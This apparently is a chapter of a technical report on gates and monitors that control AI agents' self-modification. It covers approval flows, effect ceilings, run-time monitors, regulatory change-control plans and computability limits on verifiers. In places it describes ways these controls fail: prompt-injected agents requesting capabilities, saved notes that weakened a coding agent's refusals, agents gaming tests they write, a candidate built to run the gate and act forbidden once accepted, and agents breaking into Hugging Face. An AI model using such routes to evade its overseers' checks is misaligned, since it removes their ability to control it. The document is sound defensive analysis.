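NanoClaw, software that runs AI agents in containers, applies a rule like Chrome's to self-modification. According to its documentation, an agent can ask to install software packages or to add a server that provides new tools. An administrator receives the package names, or the server's command or address, along with the agent's reason, and must approve the request before anything changes. The agent can't edit its container's settings or the code that runs it, because both are read-only.

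The documentation gives a good reason for this: an agent following malicious instructions hidden in a web page or message is likely to request more capabilities. NanoClaw also limits each request to 20 packages, and package names can't include a version or characters that would run other commands. Because the request doesn't specify a version, the administrator approves only a name, and the code behind that name may change later.

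The agent can edit its memory and standing instructions freely. These edits leave no record of approval, and the files are not under version control, so an administrator has to read the files to review the edits and rely on backups to restore earlier versions.

NanoClaw lets an agent save notes without approval. This is convenient for recording that the user prefers short answers, but it also lets the agent save strategies like those that made the coding agent SE-Agent refuse far fewer harmful requests. NanoClaw's gate would stop an agent from adding a date-formatting package without permission but would not detect a change like SE-Agent's. Requiring approval for every note would be impractical, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep every version of the notes automatically and repeat the refusal tests after a fixed number of edits.

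An agent can also install a package in the workspace of a single session without asking for approval, which NanoClaw recommends for one-off tasks. Approval isn't needed because the package won't be available in later sessions. By the definition used so far, such an installation isn't a self-modification. The package can still do harm during the session, so the container's limits have to hold whether or not anyone approved it.

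### Capabilities that fit no entry

Sometimes it is unclear whether a capability is on the list. The proposal may be too vague, or the tool may do something that nobody considered when writing the list. Using an allowlist implies refusing such proposals until somebody decides otherwise. NanoClaw likewise fails a request immediately when it can't find anyone eligible to approve it.

A refusal doesn't have to be the end of the matter. The developer can try the following, starting with the cheapest:

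1. Split the capability into single actions on named resources. Some of them may fit existing entries.
2. Narrow the tool until it fits, for example by putting the web tool behind the proxy.
3. Run the candidate in isolation and record which effects it tries to produce.
4. Ask a person, and write any approval as a narrow entry with an expiry date.

Without the last step, a one-off approval can turn into a permanent and much broader permission. If the agent may fetch one vendor's manual for one repair, the new entry should allow only that, not fetching manuals in general.

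Narrowing doesn't work for a competence that nobody can classify, because a proxy can't restrict what a model can work out. The developer can instead keep the old model, or reduce the agent's authority until the competence could do little harm even if it turned out to be dangerous.

### A ceiling that the agent can't raise

All of these decisions happen before the change, and some of them will be wrong. It is therefore useful to have a limit that still holds while the agent runs. Zhang and Zhang proposed one in July 2026. When a user gives an agent permission to work on something, the grant fixes three things:

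- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of effects that the agent may ever produce under the grant.
- The active authority, P, starts as some part of B and can change later. It contains the effects that the agent may produce now.
- The transition envelope is the list of kinds of change that the grant survives.

A monitor outside the agent checks every action that could have a protected effect, meaning one that the grant is supposed to control. The agent may give up authority at any time. To gain authority, or exchange one kind for another, it has to meet a condition in the grant, such as passing a test. The monitor then applies what Zhang and Zhang call the clamp:

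P = P_proposed ∩ B

Suppose the ceiling B is {1, 2, 3, 4} and P is {1, 2}. The agent adds a tool and proposes {1, 2, 3, 5}. If the proposal meets the condition, P becomes {1, 2, 3}. Effect 5 is excluded because it is outside B, and only a new grant from the user can change B.

The transition envelope deals with changes that may not affect P. The coding agent's envelope might include new notes and edited tests but not a new model. If the agent switches models, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the tools, credentials and permitted effects stay the same. The user gave this authority to a particular agent and might not give it to the new one.

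Zhang and Zhang list six overlapping classes of change to watch for: changes to the model or instructions, tools and credentials, sub-agents, the phase of the task, which outside text the agent keeps as lasting guidance, and the enforcement itself. A monitor could instead fingerprint the agent's entire state, but it would then suspend the grant for trivial edits.

### The non-amplification theorem

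The main result is that, under certain assumptions, no series of self-modifications can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that the user has issued. For an action a in state S, the argument is

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

The action's effects lie within what it requests. The monitor admits the action only if that request lies within the active authority, and the clamp keeps the active authority within the ceiling, B. So if B lies within the allowlist, the action's effects do too.

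This short version assumes that requests cover effects, that all authority (including a sub-agent's) stays within some ceiling, that every protected effect goes through the monitor and that the agent can't alter the monitor. A fuller version derives some of this from more practical assumptions, which could each fail for the coding agent:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
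| Complete mediation | Every protected effect goes through the monitor | The sandbox has a second network route that the monitor doesn't cover |
| Sound view | The monitor's estimate includes everything the agent can currently bring about under the grant | The harness loads a new tool without informing the monitor |
| Sound admission | The monitor admits an action only if it passes every check | A bug skips one of the checks |
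| Attenuating delegation | A sub-agent gets no more authority than its parent has and its subtask needs, and chains of sub-agents are finite | A helper starts with an administrator's credential |
| Monitor integrity | The agent can't change the monitor, its record of grants or its log | The agent can commit to the repository that holds the monitor's settings |
| Single attribution | One grant must cover all of an action's effects | The monitor combines one grant for reading with another for sending |

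The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang describe a case where only the sound view is missing. The harness loads a network service, but the monitor still has the old list of tools. The agent runs its tests, as the grant permits, and the test runner sends the results to the new service. The monitor applies its rules correctly to outdated information, so the agent can repeat the forbidden effect any number of times.

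Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is about B, not P. Suppose B contains ten effects and P starts with three, and the agent can gain the others by passing tests it can write itself. A malicious agent could write easy tests and gain all ten, so the user should be comfortable with all ten from the start. A tighter guarantee requires a condition that depends on something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluator's result or a person's signature.

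Authority also tends to build up, because evidence that once justified an increase doesn't go away. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes, but a malicious agent could earn the permissions back.

The theorem does not account for how information moves between permitted effects. If B includes both reading the private repository and sending web requests, an agent could send the source code to a stranger without leaving B. Whoever chooses B should therefore calculate its closure first and check the combined effects against the allowlist. The theorem also does not establish that an action serves the user's purpose or determine how high the ceiling should be. It guarantees little if the ceiling is high, but a low ceiling interrupts useful work.

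Zhang and Zhang regard what they call compositional drift as the main open problem. An envelope may permit both adding a software library and editing a configuration file, but the two changes together may open a network connection that neither opens alone. They have no measurements yet, so it isn't known how often real agents gain capabilities beyond their grants or how often a monitor would suspend harmless work.

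### New tools without new authority

*Agent libOS* presents a working prototype built on a similar idea. The prototype separates the tools the model can see from the actions the agent is allowed to take. Loading a skill, writing a tool or starting a sub-agent can add to the visible tools, but doesn't by itself give the agent authority over existing files or services.

Before an operation goes ahead, the runtime requires all of the following:

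- The process that asks for it is still live.
- The agent has a permission for that operation on that resource.
- The operation is within the ceiling for the current task, if there is one.
- A fixed policy or a person approves it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- The operation goes through a defined function that repeats the checks at the resource itself.

One condition can't make up for another. A person's approval, for example, doesn't replace a missing permission.

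Suppose the coding agent writes a tool for summarising log files, and the projection misses a line that sends each summary to a remote server. The gate accepts the tool because D seems to be empty. In Agent libOS, tools that agents write can reach the rest of the system only through a single channel. When the tool tries to contact the server, the runtime finds no permission for that server and blocks the request, so the summary is not sent.

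The runtime also checks where information goes, which the non-amplification theorem doesn't cover. It labels data by sensitivity and checks each destination against a list that the agent can't edit. An agent with permission to push code to a remote repository therefore can't push a file labelled secret unless the repository is cleared for secret data or a person approves that exact transfer.

*Agent libOS* reports a test with 33 scripted tasks, in which the prototype and three simpler designs carried out the same plans.

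| Design | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects that occurred | Permitted effects wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls with no further check | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before each tool call | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed categories of permitted tools | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The comparison mainly shows what goes wrong when a check is placed around the tool instead of at the resource. The simpler designs were deliberately basic, and the same project wrote the tasks, the plans and the prototype. In separate trials with a real language model, all 12 runs were safe, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

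The prototype isn't a full sandbox either. If the agent is separately allowed to run an interpreter, code in that interpreter can use Git with all the permissions of the user running the system.

A run-time check also can't detect a skill that the projection missed. If the new version is much better at finding security flaws in code it is already allowed to read, it makes the same requests as before, so there is nothing to block. The check helps only when the agent tries to use what it has found.

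### Trials on a simulated robot

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested whether a gate can keep out bad upgrades and still let a system improve. Their system is a simulated robot arm whose skills (grasping, aligning and placing objects) receive new versions. Each new version has to pass four compatibility checks:

- Interface: the rest of the system can still call the skill in the same way.
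- Policy: the skill needs no permissions beyond those allowed, and the existing rules cover what it may do.
- Behaviour: its errors, retries, timing and rule violations haven't become much worse.
- Recovery: the system can still stop the skill safely or return to the old version.

Only the policy check resembles an allowlist lookup. Qin and colleagues illustrate why the other checks are needed with the example of a new grasping skill that grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment step. Every action is still within the permitted limits, so an allowlist of actions would accept the new skill. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the alignment step.

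The new version then goes through trials, first in a sandbox with added noise and delays. Next, in a shadow trial, it receives the same live inputs as the current version but doesn't control the robot. If it passes, it takes over, and the system keeps monitoring it and can restore the old version.

The main experiment had six rounds of upgrades and 15 random seeds, meaning 15 repetitions with different random conditions. These are the averages for the last round:

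| | Never upgrade | Upgrade immediately | Upgrade through the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activations is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003), but the 60% is less precise than it looks. The spread of the results suggests that each run either ended with an unsafe version or didn't, so the 60% would be 9 of 15 runs. A smaller experiment with five seeds gave 40%, or 2 of 5. Similarly, no unsafe activations in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%.

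The gate's effect on performance is less clear. The gap between 72.9% and 67.4% could be chance (p = 0.094), but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few runs to detect a gap of this size reliably. They also claim that the gate preserves most of the benefit of upgrading, which these averages don't support. Immediate upgrades gained 7.4 points over never upgrading, while gated upgrades gained 1.9, about a quarter as much.

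The initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 harmless ones, and later stages dealt with the remaining six. The number of faulty versions blocked depended heavily on the thresholds. The checks blocked only 9 when the researchers loosened the thresholds by 10%, and all 24 when they tightened them by 10%. There were no unsafe activations at any of these settings, so the later stages made up for weak initial checks.

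Shadow trials caught 40% of the regressions that the sandbox and shadow stages detected in five runs. The sandbox had missed all of these, including every case in which a skill kept retrying erratically. A developer could run a similar trial on the coding agent by giving the candidate real requests and recording the tool calls it proposes without executing them. This would work less well on long tasks, because once the candidate chooses a different step from the current agent, it has no real result to continue from.

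It is hard to tell how many good upgrades the gate would reject in practice. In another experiment, with separate settings for simulation, real robots and robots near people, the gate caught every faulty version. The paper also reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%, which can't be right if the gate caught them all. It explains that stricter settings reject more versions, including harmless ones, so the figure may be the share of harmless versions that the gate rejected.

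The test ran entirely in a physics simulator. Returning to the old version worked about 80% of the time, but a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something. The researchers tested only three skills and planted the faults themselves, in categories that matched the four checks. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how the gate would handle a fault its designers hadn't thought of, such as one an agent introduced while improving its own code.

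## Approving kinds of change in advance

The gates described so far depend on knowing what a candidate can do, which is hard to test and impossible to list in full. Finding out what the agent changed is much easier. If the developer keeps both versions of the harness, a program can compare the files and show every line that differs. So a developer could list permitted kinds of change instead of permitted capabilities, and accept any candidate that differs from the current agent only in those ways. Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope is such a list.

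For the coding agent, the company might write:

| Permitted change | What a program checks |
|---|---|
| Set the time limit for a test run | The new value is a whole number of seconds from 10 to 60 |
| Add a page to the documentation index | The page is on one of the five approved sites |
| Update a library | The new version only fixes bugs, according to its version number, and has the publisher's signature |
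| Save a note about a user's preferences | The note follows a fixed form and has at most 200 characters |

None of these checks needs an estimate of K(a'). If an edit touches anything else, the proposal goes to the full gate.

Such a list works best when a kind of change has few possible results. The time limit can take 51 values, so the company could test the agent with all of them before approving the range. If it permitted changes to two other settings, with five values and two, there would be 510 combinations, which may still be practical to test if each test is quick. A change such as "fine-tune the model on past tasks" has practically unlimited possible results, and testing one of them gives little evidence about the others.

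Let c be a kind of change, and c(a) the set of candidates that it could produce from agent a. Approving c in advance is safe only if

K(a') \ K(a) ⊆ L for every a' in c(a)

and this has to remain true for every later agent that the gate might accept. It is the original rule again, except that the developer makes one projection for the whole kind instead of one for each proposal. That saves a lot of work, but a single exception is enough to make the approval unsound.

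### Permitted changes with unforeseen effects

Suppose the coding agent raises its time limit from 10 seconds to 60. The list permits this, though whoever approved the range was probably thinking about slow tests. A script the agent runs as a test can guess one password a second, and each guess has an independent 2% chance of being right. The longer limit raises the chance of guessing the password in one run from 18% to 70%. By the earlier definition, this may be a new competence, since it brings a task within the agent's budget.

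The problem also arises in real systems. The context management that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores and the saved strategies that weakened SE-Agent's refusals would both look like routine maintenance if they appeared on a list of changes.

Spot checks don't help much if the bad effects are rare. Suppose one in 200 changes of an approved kind adds a forbidden capability, and the agent makes 400 such changes. There is about an 87% chance that at least one is bad. If the developer fully tests a random 5% of the changes, and the tests never miss, the chance of catching even one bad change is under 10%.

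### Change control plans for medical devices

Regulators have used lists of changes for products that need frequent updates. In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device who wants to use such a plan include three things:

1. A description of the modifications it plans to make.
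2. The method it will use to develop, validate and implement them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the modifications in the plan without a new submission for each one.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan might include retraining the software on images from new scanners. The protocol could require testing on 2,000 scans the software has never seen, with a minimum sensitivity and specificity that the company sets beforehand. The impact assessment might cover the risk that the new version raises more false alarms on images from older scanners, and how the company would detect this.

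The exemption covers only what is in the plan. If the company wants the software to find fractures as well, or retrains it but skips part of the protocol, the ordinary rules apply and may require a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for this decision and appendices with example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The plan therefore lists changes and also requires every new version to pass a test. The test is useful because the software has one job, and doctors can usually establish the right answer. Retraining also does not change which actions the software can take. However badly the retraining goes, the software can only mark scans, so any harm has to come from a wrong or missing mark. A coding agent with a shell is not limited to such a narrow output, so it could pass every test of its repairs while becoming able to do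 something unrelated.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff. Before selling one, the provider (the company responsible for it under the Act) must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment if the system undergoes a "substantial modification".

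Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

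On a natural reading, the reference to performance means that the provider of an agent that retrains itself has to say how its performance may change, and can't just write "the system will retrain weekly" and treat every result as planned. The provider therefore still has to do some of the projection that a list of changes was supposed to avoid.

Most of this has yet to be tried in practice. The EU delayed many duties for high-risk systems through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and machinery.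 SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the requirements that a conformity assessment checks.

### Compute as a measure of change

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. A company that modifies somebody else's model may become the provider of the modified version, with duties of its own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

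Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses training compute as an indicator. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

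A modifier who can't find or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, the most capable class.

It isn't entirely clear how strict the criterion is. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the only way for a modifier to become a provider, whereas Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes compute as only one possible sign of a significant change. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. If a company retrains a model four times, using 10% of the original compute each time, the total of 40% exceeds a third, but no single run does.

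Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can usually calculate it from records of the training run, without testing the model. A very large run is also a good reason to expect new capabilities. But a small one is a poor reason to expect none. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have used

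6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

so a third is 2 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the same model once on 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 3 × 10¹⁶. One could repeat that run more than six million times before reaching the threshold. Yet Snell and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were often enough to reveal an ability in a model that had scored at chance.

Editing the harness or switching to another published model uses no training compute. Compute can also overstate a change, because a long run on repetitive data may teach the model very little. A gate could therefore require more tests when a change meets the one-third criterion, but falling below it can't justify skipping tests. The Commission designed the criterion to decide who has legal duties, and leaving out most fine-tuning may be reasonable for that purpose.

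The criterion also applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later changes by the original provider count as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute they use.

### When developers repeat their evaluations

The companies that train the most capable models have their own rules for testing a model again after it changes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of its thresholds for severe harm, unless an existing report on its safeguards covers the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

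- Every frontier model that it plans to release.
- Any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including significant agents that only its staff use.
- A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.
- An incremental update or distilled model (one trained to imitate another) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

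The last of these triggers is awkward because someone has to notice the gain before running the evaluation that would measure it. If OpenAI has found a model to be below its "High" threshold, it also doesn't ordinarily require additional safety measures for a fine-tuned version of that model, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

That framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. (OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before.)

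OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. For models under the EU Act, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting those risks no longer holds. The causes it mentions are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model.

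The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 relies more on a schedule. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, not with every release. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models do.

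This comparison is with the strongest models so far, not with the changed model's previous version, so a small model could gain every ability of a larger one without triggering an analysis. That makes sense for judging whether the company has created a new danger, but it would be the wrong comparison for a gate, because the small model may run in an agent whose allowlist doesn't permit those abilities.

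Testing more often doesn't always make the tests better. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days late, and that the delay allowed better elicitation. Anthropic then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring safety checks whether or not anyone has noticed a gain in capability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before wider release. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities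 and for what it can access.

### If the agent proposes the change

Regulators and companies wrote these rules for changes made by developers. They assume that people choose the change, know it is happening and answer for the result. If an agent proposes the change, a developer would have to add several things.

The gate would have to classify each change itself. A manufacturer that misdescribes an update risks trouble with the FDA, but an agent's description may be unintentionally wrong. To fix wrong answers, Irregular's agent replaced a model that other services used. A program should compare the complete old and new versions, including the weights, and send the proposal to the full gate if any difference falls outside the list.

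The agent must not write the tests for its own modification. In a change control plan, the manufacturer sets out the validation method before making the modification. An agent that writes the tests afterward will probably test the fault it was trying to fix, even if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The developer should keep the tests where the agent can't read or edit them. The plan should also say where training examples may come from. Otherwise, a rule that permits retraining on "past tasks" could let private details into the training data, as in Irregular's test.

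An agent can also make many more attempts than a company would. The chance that the gate wrongly approves a change grows with each variant of a rejected proposal, just as it does with each new update, so the plan needs a limit on resubmissions. Resubmitting a rejected proposal should count towards the limit even if the agent rewords the description.

Review schedules designed for human developers would be too slow. An agent that makes ten approved changes a day makes about 1,800 in six months, so a review every six months would cover their combined result. The developer could instead require a full set of capability tests after every 50 changes, or sooner if the training compute used since the last full test exceeds a fixed limit. For the coding agent, that would mean a full test at least every five days.

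The trigger also has to work when nobody knows there is a new version, because an agent with access to the training tools and the deployment system can replace a model overnight. The service that loads models and harness code should refuse any version without a recorded approval, and the agent should have no credential that lets it record one. For the same reason, the list of permitted changes must never include edits to the list itself, the tests or the record of approvals.

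Finally, someone must be able to withdraw an approval. If the company discovers that a longer time limit helps the agent guess passwords, removing that entry from the list only prevents future changes of that kind. The agent may already be running with a 60-second limit, and other changes may have passed their tests under that limit. The record should therefore show which entry each accepted change relied on, so that the company can restore the old limit and retest every change made since it was raised.

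## What no automatic check can guarantee

Better tests reduce a gate's mistakes, but no program can judge every candidate correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

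"Never acts outside the allowlist" is a property of this kind, because some agents stay within the list and others don't, and two agents that always behave identically either both comply or both fail to. Rice's theorem covers only the output that a program computes from its input, but an agent also acts while it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the result to observable behaviour, including operations outside the output.

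A short argument, which that paper credits to Alfonseca and colleagues, shows why no gate can be right about every agent. For any program M that only calculates, we can build an agent that runs M and, if M finishes, does something forbidden, such as sending private data to a stranger. This agent exceeds the allowlist exactly when M finishes. A gate that was right about every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

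A program can check properties of the code itself, such as whether a tool's code has fewer than 100 lines or contains the name of a network function. But a gate has to determine what the agent will do, which is harder. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from Rice's theorem that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over every input. This is true of a verifier that has to handle every program, but a particular program may be easy to verify. If an agent's code prints the date and stops, a simple gate can confirm that it does nothing else.

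### A candidate that runs the gate

Rice's theorem doesn't show which candidates a gate will get wrong. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct one for any gate. They treat agents as programs and give each program q a score J(q), which is 1 if q finishes and outputs 1 when its input is 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate V(p, q) must always finish, and should accept q as a replacement for p exactly when J(q) > J(p). The argument goes as follows:

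1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V(p, q). It outputs 0 if the gate accepts q, and 1 if the gate rejects q.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has accepted a candidate that is no better than p, so it isn't sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

Step 2 requires q to run the gate on its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. For any computable function f that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). Here, f takes the code e and returns a program that runs V(p, e) and outputs the opposite of its verdict.

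The score is deliberately simple, but the argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It mainly adds the candidate itself, which is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

Even an easier task is impossible, in which a program reads the code that generates the proposals and only has to return one improvement if the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate. The generator can propose a q that outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. If the program picks q, q is no better than p, and if it picks anything else, it misses the only improvement.

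### The same argument for an allowlist

Moser and colleagues prove their theorem for improvement. The version below, which is not in their paper, adapts it to capabilities. Let a be the present agent, L the allowlist, and G a gate that always finishes. Let x be an effect that is not on L and that a can't produce. The candidate q first runs G(a, q), and what it does next depends on the result.

| Gate's decision | What q then does | Capability difference D | The gate's mistake |
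|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Produces x | {x} | It accepted a candidate that exceeds L, so it isn't sound |
| Reject | Stops | Empty | It rejected a candidate that stays within L, so it isn't complete |

The proof has to be redone with a different acceptance rule, D ⊆ L, because replacing "improves" with "stays within the allowlist" in the theorem doesn't give this result. The present agent already stays within the list, so a candidate that does the same is no improvement on it. The proof still works under the new rule because q can select either a behaviour that satisfies the rule or one that violates it.

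The gate G must finish running on q. If it ran forever, q would never get past its first step and so would never produce x. G would then have failed to accept an acceptable candidate.

The recursion theorem provides the code, but the candidate also needs enough time and memory to run the gate. A coding agent can already run programs, so whether it can run the gate depends only on the gate's size and the agent's limits.

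D must reflect what q would actually do. When the gate rejects q, q never reaches the instruction to produce x, though its code still contains it. Static analysers such as Capslock would still list x, because they also count code that never runs. A gate that relied on such an analyser would always reject q, and q would never expose an error in it, but the gate would also reject many harmless agents for instructions they never carry out.

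Finally, the surrounding system has to permit x. If a monitor outside the agent blocks x, accepting q does no harm. The non-amplification theorem is consistent with Rice's theorem because its monitor checks each action when the agent requests it and never has to predict what a program will do.

These worst-case results don't imply that a useful gate is impossible or that any real agent contains such a candidate. A milder form of the problem is more likely in practice. An agent that sees which of its proposals the gate accepted can learn to predict what it will accept, and may then write proposals that are better at passing the gate than at doing what the gate's owner wants.

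### Randomness and secrecy

Flipping coins doesn't let a gate escape the theorem, even though the candidate q has to predict the gate's decision and its own run of the gate could then give a different answer from the real one. Suppose a random gate gave the right answer for every candidate with a probability of at least two thirds. A second program, with no randomness, could try every sequence of coin flips that the gate might use and calculate how often the gate accepts. If the gate flips ten coins and accepts on 700 of the 1,024 possible sequences, its chance of accepting is 68%, so the second program accepts. If the gate accepts on 300, the second program rejects. The second program would be right about every candidate, which the theorem has already ruled out, so the random gate can't exist either.

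Keeping the gate's code secret has a similar limit. It stops an agent from deliberately building q, but q is still a possible program that the gate would misjudge, so the gate still isn't right about every candidate. Secrecy protects against a particular attacker, and Moser and colleagues warn that the protection wears off as an agent makes queries, sees decisions or reads leaked comments from a reviewer. A gate that learns from past cases is also fallible, because in each state it can reach, it misjudges some candidate.

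Both measures can still be worthwhile. A developer cares about the candidates an agent actually proposes, and an agent that can't predict the gate is less likely to propose one that exploits it.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not an algorithm of the kind they cover. But this is no evidence that the person will be right, and an overworked reviewer may well do worse than a program.

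### Gates that may reject good candidates

A gate can be sound or complete, but not both. A gate that rejects every modification is sound, but other gates that are sound and incomplete are more useful.

One option is to restrict the language in which the agent can propose changes. Suppose the coding agent may not write code for new web tools, but may fill in a form with a list of sites and a limit on requests. A fixed program reads the form and makes the requests. The gate only has to compare two lists and two numbers, so it can judge every form correctly, as long as the fixed program does what its developer believes. However, the agent can't propose anything the form has no field for.

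Another option is to require a proof with each proposal. The agent might submit a new web tool together with a proof, in a formal language, that every address the tool requests comes from the approved index. Finding the proof may be difficult, but a program can check it by verifying that each line follows from earlier ones. The gate rejects any proposal without a valid proof. If the proof system is sound and its assumptions about the machine are true, the gate never accepts a tool that breaks the rule.

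The Gödel machine has a gate of this kind, but its proofs show that a rewrite increases expected utility, an estimate of how well the machine will do. Such a proof would not protect against forbidden capabilities unless the utility function penalized them. Enforcing an allowlist requires a proof that D lies within L.

A gate that relies on proofs has to reject infinitely many good candidates. Moser and colleagues show this for improvements, and a similar argument works for an allowlist. A program can list every candidate that has a valid proof by working through all possible proofs in order. If only finitely many compliant candidates were missing, somebody could add them by hand, and the program would then list every compliant candidate. A second program could identify any non-compliant candidate by running it until it did something forbidden. Running both programs side by side would eventually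 settle whether any given candidate complied, which would contradict Rice's theorem.

The second program in that argument relies on the fact that running a candidate can show that it exceeds the allowlist but can't show that it never will. A tester could run the candidate on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, then on three for three, and so on. If the candidate does something forbidden on the 40th input after 9,000 steps, the tester will see it by round 9,000. If it never does anything forbidden, the testing never ends, and the tester can never rule out a violation in the next round. *No finite rulebook* traces this difference to the Rice–Shapiro theorem, by which a program can confirm a property of behaviour only from a finite amount of that behaviour.

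A monitor only has to recognise a forbidden act when the agent is about to commit it, so it can enforce some rules that no algorithm can decide in advance, provided that violations show up after a finite time. *No finite rulebook* cites earlier work by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, who found that analysing programs in advance can enforce only rules that an algorithm can decide.

### Fixed limits on time and proposals

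A gate can be both sound and complete if its task has fixed limits. Moser and colleagues limit the gate to B proposals, with at most T_E steps to generate each one and at most T steps to run it. The score counts only what a program does within T steps. The gate tries the proposals in turn and returns the first that beats the present agent. If T is 1,000,000, B is 100 and T_E is 10,000, this takes at most about 102 million simulated steps, including the test of the present agent. The gate always finishes, and it finds an improvement in this limited score whenever the proposals include one.

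The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it has to run the gate, which simulates candidates for up to T steps each. It therefore runs out of time before it can output anything, and scores 0.

For an allowlist, running out of time has the opposite effect. Suppose the gate accepts a candidate if it does nothing forbidden within T steps. The candidate q from the table spends all those steps running the gate, so it does nothing forbidden in the test and the gate accepts it. If nothing stops q in use, it eventually finishes running the gate, gets the result "accept", and produces x. The gate's guarantee was correct, but it covered only the first T steps. The harness should therefore also stop every run in use after T steps. The agent also shouldn't be able to save its progress and continue in the next run. If it can, the developer has to test the runs together.

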